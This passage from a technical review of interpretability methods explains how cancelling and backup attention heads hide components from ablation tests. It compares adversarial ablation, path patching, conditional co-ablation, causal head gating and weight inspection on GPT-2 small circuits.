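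Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuits than in the intact model. One node responded to female names in its circuit but to male names in the intact model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends back to the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence.

The circuits could also fail on slightly different inputs. Drori pruned on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. The correct pronoun in these sentences is both the one that matches the first name and the opposite of the one that matches the second. These two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The model still chose correctly 81% of the time on such sentences, so it must mostly have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a good score on the original sentences, but many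 of these had found the rule based on the second name, which is nearly always wrong when the genders match.

Not all of this is path cancellation. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the final rescaling amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori froze the rescaling at its usual value, the circuits became much larger. Drori blames the pruning method for these problems and doesn't draw conclusions about training with sparse weights.

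A researcher who works on splitting models into parameter components replied to Drori's post, arguing more generally that in a large enough network, a search can produce almost any output with very few nodes by ablating important nodes that cancel each other in the right way. The researcher suggested using an optimization procedure, called the adversary, to choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, rather than ablating all of them at once. The adversary looks for the choice that makes the result as bad as possible, and the circuit passes if it still performs well.

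A circuit that omits heads C and D, which write +1 and −1, would fail this test, because the adversary can ablate D alone.

An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), used a milder version of this test that randomly chooses what to ablate and by how much. Random ablation can miss omitted components that cancel when there are many small ones. Suppose a circuit omits 100 components, 50 that each add 0.1 to the score and 50 that each subtract 0.1. Ablating all of them leaves the score unchanged. Ablating each with a 50% chance typically shifts it by about 0.5, whereas ablating only the 50 that subtract shifts it by 5.

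*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* combines random and adversarial choices of what to ablate. The researchers asked which parts of a small language model predict a closing angle bracket after an opening bracket and the letters u and v. A graph of 14 parts predicted the bracket correctly when everything outside it was simply ablated, but failed completely when an adversary chose the ablations. Pruning with the adversary on a version of the prompt that stopped after u left a graph of 162 parts. The small graph did identify important parts, since ablating two of them in the full model cut the probability of the bracket from 55% to 5%. The researchers wrote in their announcement of the paper that results like this cast some doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods find.

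The adversary can also be too strong, because it can make thousands of individually harmless errors add up. The decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* held up reasonably well against 20 steps of adversarial optimization but collapsed by 160, and the researchers don't think complete robustness would be desirable. The reply to Drori suggests making the adversary use one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't exploit the noise in each.

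The adversarial test also has a weakness when one head responds to another. The table shows four possible circuits for the toy model, all of which include the other components. Each number is the largest difference the test can produce between the circuit's score and the model's.

| Circuit also contains | Ablate everything else | Completeness | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
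| B only | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| A only | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adversary exposes the circuit with neither head by ablating B and leaving A running. A circuit with only B passes this test even though it omits A, which B suppresses, because the adversary can only switch A on or off and B compensates either way. That circuit fails the completeness test, which removes B from both the circuit and the model and so leaves A unopposed in the model. Only the circuit with both heads does well on all three tests.

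### Does a component with no net effect belong?

The tests disagree partly because they rest on different ideas of what a cause is. Hitchcock distinguishes net effects from component effects, including in *A Tale of Two Effects* (2001). Ablating a head and letting the rest of the model respond measures only its net effect. A's net effect is small, and it would be zero if B cancelled A exactly.

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), defined two kinds of cause that correspond to these effects. X is a total cause of Y if X has a net effect on Y. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes runs from X to Y and changing X changes Y while everything off the chain is held fixed at some value. If B cancelled A exactly, A would be a contributing cause of the score but not a total cause.

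Wang and colleagues used something close to the contributing standard when they checked their circuit for unnecessary heads. They kept a head if there was at least one set of other heads whose removal left a model in which removing the head changed the score. For every head in the circuit, they found a change of at least 1% of the model's score. A would pass too, because once B is gone, removing A takes the score from 3.5 to 1.5.

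The contributing standard, however, includes too much. Almost every head writes something along its direct path to the output, so a circuit made of everything with a component effect would be nearly the whole network, and researchers would need a threshold here as well. A short description that reproduces GPT-2's choices may be more useful than a complete one to someone who only wants to know how it chooses a name in sentences like these. That reader loses little if the description omits two heads that together contribute 0.2.

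Knowing why components cancel may help in deciding which to keep. Weinberger, in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (2018), points out that calling a balance between two paths improbable assumes that the paths' strengths have separate causes. The balance might be a coincidence, or something might coordinate the paths. Copy suppression is coordinated, because the suppressing head reads earlier heads' predictions and counteracts them. Leaving it out therefore omits a rule the model follows. Thousands of constant offsets that happen to sum to a small number involve no such rule, so a circuit loses less by leaving them out.

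Researchers have the strongest reason to keep A and B in the circuit when they want to predict what happens after a change. Suppose an engineer strengthens A by half, so that it adds 3.0 instead of 2.0. A circuit that contains A but not B predicts that the score will rise by 1.0. In the model, B then contributes −2.7, and the score rises by only 0.1. If the engineer deletes B instead, the score more than doubles, which a circuit with neither head does not predict.

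Real edits have the same kind of problem. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers rewrote one small part of a model by hand so that it completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also changed some unrelated predictions. They suspect this was partly because another layer between the edited part and the output can respond to the change.

Components can stop cancelling on new inputs, even if no one edits the model. If B is a copy-suppression head, it is inactive when A promotes a word that hasn't appeared in the prompt, so the model scores 3.5 where the small circuit predicts 1.5. Heads that cancel on one task can also support the right answer on another, as some of the cancelling heads in Pythia do. A circuit that omits heads because they make no difference on one set of prompts is therefore unreliable on others.

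## Which experiments bring a cancelled component to light?

In the toy model, ablating head A changes the score by only 0.2, so a search drops the head. When B is ablated, the model scores 3.5 with A and 1.5 without it, which reveals A's full contribution of 2.0. This comparison is between two ablated models and doesn't involve the intact one. Mazaheri and colleagues have built a theory of causal discovery on comparisons of this kind.

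### A guarantee that survives cancellation

Cancellation needs at least two paths, so X's effect on Y cannot be cancelled if the arrow from X to Y is the only directed path between them. Mazaheri and colleagues call such a Y a "most immediate child" of X. In their gene example, B is a most immediate child of A, but C is not, because A also reaches C through B. Every variable that affects anything has at least one most immediate child, since its earliest child in causal order cannot be reached through any other child.

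Their assumption, intervention-immediacy faithfulness, says that intervening on a variable changes its immediate children, even when other variables are held fixed. Holding a variable fixed removes it from the graph, which can turn a more distant child into an immediate one. With gene B fixed, for instance, C becomes an immediate child of A. The interventions have to be "hard", meaning they cut a variable off from its causes, as a gene knockout or an ablation does. If an intervention only nudged B, B would still respond to A, and A would still affect C through B.

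The algorithm has two stages:

1. Intervene on each variable alone and record what changes. Then chain the results together. If A changes B, and B changes C, list A as a possible cause of C even if C didn't move when A did.
2. For each possible arrow, find the smallest set of variables that blocks every other route between its two ends. Hold that set fixed, intervene on the start of the arrow as well, and delete the arrow if the end doesn't change.

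Under the assumption, this recovers the true graph. The number of interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, and each intervention involves at most κ + 1 variables. Here κ is the largest number of routes from one variable to another that share no intermediate variable, counted over pairs with no arrow between them. Blocking κ such routes requires fixing κ variables, and the extra one is the variable under test.

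Suppose B cancels A exactly, and the intact toy model scores 1.5. Ablating A changes B but leaves the score at 1.5. Ablating B raises the score to 3.5. So in the first stage, the researcher lists A as a possible cause of the score, by way of B. In the second stage, the researcher holds B at zero and ablates A too, and the score falls from 3.5 to 1.5. The researcher therefore keeps the arrow from A to the score, which the PC algorithm and a search based on single ablations would both have deleted.

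In a linear system, the assumption holds at strength λ exactly when every coefficient is at least λ in absolute value, regardless of how competing paths sum. If the coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the share of draws that violate it is at most λ times the number of arrows. A graph with one source, eight intermediates and one target has 16 arrows, so at λ = 0.01 at most 16% of draws violate the assumption. Uhler and colleagues found near violations of causal faithfulness in over 99.9% of draws for that graph. The comparison is rough, because λ limits coefficients in the first figure and partial correlations in the second.

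Mazaheri and colleagues also tested the algorithm on simulated graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows. With strong interventions and no limit on how many variables it could hold fixed, it got about four arrows wrong per graph. When the simulations included cancelling paths, two methods that rely on independence tests got 15 to 19 wrong. The comparison somewhat favored the new algorithm, which could request extra experiments on several variables at once, while the other two methods had only the single-variable data. The new algorithm lost its advantage when each intervention shifted a variable by only one standard deviation of the noise.

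### What carries over to a transformer

The first stage is unnecessary in a transformer because the architecture already determines which connections are possible. Only the second stage is needed, to measure how much each connection matters on a particular task. GPT-2 small has 9,504 connections between heads in different layers and 144 from heads to the output, or 9,648 in all.

The limit on how many variables an experiment changes is central to the theorem but hardly matters for a neural network. Each additional gene makes a biologist's experiment harder, but a program can overwrite the outputs of 132 heads as easily as one. The compute an experiment on a network needs depends on how many times the model has to run.

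Even when the wiring is known, researchers still have to choose what value to hold a component at. In the theory, each variable has only one possible intervention, but an interpretability researcher can set B to zero, to an average or to its usual output. This choice doesn't change the measured effect of A, because ablating A causes a 2.0-point drop whether B is held at zero or frozen at −1.8.

The effect of ablating a backup head depends on where the researcher holds the primary head. Head P adds 2.0 to the score, and its backup adds nothing while P works and 1.8 when P is gone. If the researcher holds P at its usual output, ablating the backup does nothing. If the researcher holds P at zero, ablating the backup lowers the score by 1.8. Intervention-immediacy faithfulness allows paths that cancel but not redundancy, so the backup in the intact model violates even this assumption. Its only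 path to the score is direct, yet ablating it changes nothing.

### Measuring one route at a time

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues devised to find the name movers, is the most direct way to separate a head's routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned it into a general test. They rewrite the network so that any component feeding several others appears once for each of them. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, then becomes

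output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where the four x's are copies of the same input, one for each path. A researcher who claims that only some paths matter feeds the real text into those copies and a different text into the others. If the claim is right, the output should hardly change.

In the toy model, corrupting only the copy of A's output that goes to the score changes the score by −2.0, and corrupting only the copy that goes to B changes it by +1.8. An ordinary ablation of A affects both copies at once, so it shows only the sum of the two effects, −0.2.

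Measuring the direct route for every head in GPT-2 small takes one clean run, one corrupted run and 144 patched runs. Multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix approximates its direct contribution to each logit without any extra runs.

The cancelling that the test detects depends on which components the researcher freezes. Wang and colleagues froze later heads but let the MLPs recompute, so their "direct" effects already include any cancelling by the MLPs. This could hide much of the cancelling in the larger models where Patrawala and colleagues found that MLPs do most of the correcting. Freezing the MLPs as well would reveal it.

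Heads that act only through other heads have no direct effect on the output, so a researcher must also patch the connections between heads to find them. As paths get longer, there are soon too many to test. Each layer either lies on a path or doesn't, so GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers give 2²⁴ paths, about 17 million, even without splitting the attention layers into heads.

### Ablating again once a partner has gone

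A researcher who suspects that two heads are linked can ablate each one alone and then both together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of two heads as the drop in score from ablating both, minus the two separate drops. It equals the amount by which either head's effect changes once the other is gone. Here it is for the two toy pairs:

| Pair | Drop without the earlier head | Drop without the later head | Drop without both | Cross-interaction |
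|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and its suppressor B | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.2 | +1.8 |
| P and its backup | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.8 |

The interaction is the same in both rows, so it shows that the earlier head does more than its ablation suggests, but not why. As before, the drop from ablating the later head alone distinguishes the two cases.

In the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, all 36 pairs of a head that steers the name movers and a head that helps detect the repeated name have negative interactions. Each head in these pairs does less when the other is missing, as expected of heads that work in series. All eight pairs of a steering head and a negative head have positive interactions. The steering heads make the name movers favor "Mary", and the negative heads then push "Mary" down, so the two kinds of head oppose each other even though the name movers act between them. A positive interaction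 therefore doesn't show that one head reads the other's output directly.

Testing heads in pairs can still understate the effect of a head that has several suppressors. When a researcher ablates head 10.7, head 11.10 suppresses more, so a name mover's effect stays partly hidden until the researcher ablates both.

### Conditional co-ablation

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues replace the single suspected partner with a group. The researcher first names a primary set S, such as the three name movers. The method then ranks every other head u by how much its effect grows when S is removed:

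growth of u = E(ablating u, with S removed) − E(ablating u, with S present)

E measures the size of the change in the model's predictions. It is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over the prompts. E uses a variance because raising all the logits equally changes neither the variance nor the predictions. Computing the score requires neither gradients nor the right answer. With 141 candidate heads, it takes 283 runs in addition to the clean one.

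The argument for removing S first is a small constructed model. Its output is

base + [q + (1 − q)b] · w

where q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone, b is the backup's activation (normally 1), and w is the contribution that the task needs. When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating the backup therefore does nothing, and the slope of the output with respect to b is also zero. An irrelevant head that doesn't appear in the formula can have the same activation, the same slope and the same null result. Any score computed from those three quantities must rank the two heads equally. When q = 0, the bracket equals b, and ablating the backup removes w.

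Gong and colleagues also prove that when a set of components is removed, the change in a head's effect exactly equals the sum of all its interactions with that set. With three name movers there are seven interactions, one with each name mover, one with each pair and one with all three. Removing all three together measures the sum of these interactions, but those with opposite signs can still cancel within it. Measuring only the interactions with individual name movers takes 567 runs, compared with 283 for joint removal, and works almost as well on this circuit.

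### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues listed in GPT-2 small. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so a random ranking scores about 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
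| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The ranking depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three, the researchers kept the 16 that most resembled the name movers in the damage they caused, the change in the output and their depth in the network. Using each as the primary set gave an average of about 0.40, worse than guessing. One name mover alone was enough to give 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the result to 0.74.

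The test is somewhat biased toward the method, because Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads by their direct effect after the name movers were ablated, which is close to what the method measures. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution scores even higher, at 0.971. To check for this bias, Gong and colleagues made a second list of five dormant heads without ablating any name movers. Three of the five were also on the original list, and the method scored 0.983.

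The top of the ranking is less impressive than the overall score, since only four of the eight backups are among its first eight heads. This may be due as much to the list of backups as to the method. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight hardly change when the name movers are removed, so even a perfect measure of growth wouldn't rank those three highly.

The proof applies only to scores based on one head at a time and to a backup that is perfectly dormant. Real backups leave other traces in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers gives 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name from the last word gives 0.96. Neither ranking requires an ablation, but the second relies on knowing what a name mover does. The heads whose output size follows that of the name movers were also a poor substitute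 for the real backups. Removing them along with the name movers produced a logit difference further from the documented result than removing random heads did.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the heads they had found filled the gap in the circuit. They measured how much the score falls when the name movers are removed, once in the full model and once in the circuit, and called the difference the circuit's incompleteness. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding the top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, below the 0.30 for the circuit with the documented backups, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. They tested only one removed set, the same one they had used to choose the heads. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion covers every set, and their greedy search had found gaps of up to 3.09.

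Evidence from other settings is weaker. Growth predicted which heads were responsible for the repair in eleven of twelve experiments on GPT-2 small with different prompts and primary sets, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the ten top-ranked heads together with four induction heads did more damage than removing ten random ones. An improved form of attribution patching, which does not use the damaged model, did about as well on average. So far, the large advantage over intact-model scores has been shown in only one circuit.

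### Why growth passes over suppressors

Suppose the primary set is head A. Ablating suppressor B changes the score by 1.8 while A is present and by 0 after A is removed. B's effect shrinks, so it goes to the bottom of the ranking, and a backup whose effect grows from 0 to 1.8 goes to the top. The researchers chose a signed score because they were looking for heads that take over.

Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that slightly more than half of the compensation comes from heads that aren't on the backup list. Removing the name movers takes away 2.52 points of direct contribution to the logit difference. The eight backups compensate for 1.11 of this, rising from 0.57 to 1.68, and the other 133 heads compensate for 1.17, moving from −0.77 to +0.39. The paper doesn't break this last figure down, but the two negative heads probably account for much of it. When heads were ranked by the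 change in direct contribution instead, head 10.7 repeatedly appeared in the top eight.

Reading the bottom of the list as well as the top would require no further experiments, but the bottom contains heads that steer the name movers as well as suppressors, because they too lose much of their effect when the name movers are removed. In the intact model, ablating a suppressor raises the score for the right answer and ablating a steering head lowers it, so the sign of the effect distinguishes them.

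Conditional co-ablation should also work in reverse. If the primary set is B, A's effect grows from 0.2 to 2.0 and A moves to the top of the ranking. So the method can find a suppressed head if the researcher already knows the suppressor. It doesn't address how to choose the primary set, and single ablation would never select a fully cancelled head for it. Path patching can identify suppressors to put in the set, because suppressors in the last layers have large direct effects.

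### Separate scores for helping and hurting

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They keep the model's weights fixed and train all the gates together to make the model predict a task's text better. They do this twice, with a slight push towards 1 the first time and towards 0 the second. The gate of a head that helps stays high both times, the gate of a head that hurts stays low both times, and the gate of an irrelevant head follows the push.

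Fitting the gates jointly should expose both heads in the toy model. Training would close B's gate because B suppresses the right answer, and A's gate would then stay open because A is worth 2.0 without B. The method learns only one number per head, so fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, and it doesn't need matched pairs of prompts.

The labels aren't stable across runs. Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting from ten random starting points on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Across the tasks, 84% of heads counted as helping or hurting in at least one run, but few did so in every run. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a grammar task, 59% of heads hurt in at least one run and none hurt in all ten. They take this as evidence that the models contain many overlapping circuits, each sufficient for the task. If either of two heads is enough, the starting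 point can determine which gate stays open, so a list of opposing heads from a single run is not very reliable.

### Measures that can't average to zero

Some components seem to have no effect only because researchers average over examples too early, which lets effects in opposite directions cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute difference between the original and altered model on each example before averaging. They applied this demanding standard to a textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer model. Tested separately, each of the account's three parts explained between 49% and 64% of the heads' effect, and together the three explained 28%.

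Averaging first is sometimes the right choice, because researchers can use it to cancel an irrelevant effect on purpose. If the task is to say which of two animals is bigger, a model's general preference for common words affects the answer but has nothing to do with animals. Including the same questions with "smaller" makes that preference cancel out in the average.

Different measures can also disagree about the same ablation. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tend to be active together, ablated each group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size. For one group in Pythia 1B, the loss rose 1.95 standard deviations more than it did for the random groups, while the correct token's logit fell 52.5 standard deviations more. Xu suggests that later components rebuild part of what the group contributed.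 With only five random groups, the standard deviation is uncertain, so the raw changes are safer to rely on than these ratios. In another model, ablating a group lowered the loss, so a test for damage alone would have discarded that group.

Per-prompt measures require no extra runs, only keeping each prompt's results separate. But neither they nor KL divergence can find head A, because its total effect is 0.2 on every prompt and no way of summarizing that effect gives 2.0.

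### Reading opposition from the weights

Ablation doesn't change a model's weights, so self-repair can't distort them. Wang and colleagues used the weights to compute what the negative heads would write if they attended to a given word, and McDougall and colleagues ran a larger version of this check on head 10.7. A head that would lower that word's logit is a candidate suppressor, and researchers can run this test on all 144 heads without ablating anything.

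Inspecting a head's weights can't show whether the head attends to the word on a given task. It also works only for heads whose output can be read as words. A head that acts by redirecting another head's attention, as the steering heads do, leaves no obvious trace in the vocabulary. The researcher also has to decide in advance what kind of opposition to look for. In the dose experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, alignment between weights only partly predicted the measured responses, which supports using weights to propose candidates and interventions to confirm them.

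### The cost of looking

These are the requirements for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, on one batch of prompts and leaving out the shared reference runs:

| Method | Runs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate each head | 144 | Suppressed heads and dormant backups |
| Patch each head's direct route | 144 | Heads that act only through others |
| GradDrop | 12 forward, 12 backward | Gives estimates, not exact effects |
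| Conditional co-ablation | 283 per primary set | Suppressors, which rank last |
| Patch every connection | 9,648 | Routes with several steps |
| Ablate every pair | 10,296 | Effects shared among three or more heads |
| Causal head gating | Repeated training of the gates | Labels change between runs |
| Read the weights | No ablations | Whether the head is active on the task |

Gong and colleagues timed their experiments on a single GPU with 48 prompts. Ablating the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time took 2.9 seconds in total. At that rate, all pairs would take three and a half minutes and all triples under three hours. The same pass took three minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, so all pairs would take about 26 hours and all triples about a year. Testing every subset is impossible even for GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that exact methods are intractable for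 models of current interest, and suggest grouping heads by function to narrow the search.

More elaborate interventions also take the model further from anything it does on real text, and the replacement value affects how far. Zeros and averages can both create unnatural states, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes for zeros and Gao and colleagues note for averages. A value from another prompt is natural for that component, but combining it with the rest of the current run can still produce a state that no prompt would. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software toolkit for circuit discovery, reports that the choice of replacement value can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so the toolkit runs several checks instead of one.

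Comparing two ablated states may reduce this problem, because an artifact that appears in both tends to subtract out. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking using zeros, averages, values from other prompts and random noise as the replacement values. Conditional co-ablation scored between 0.94 and 0.97, while ranking by single ablations scored between 0.60 and 0.75.
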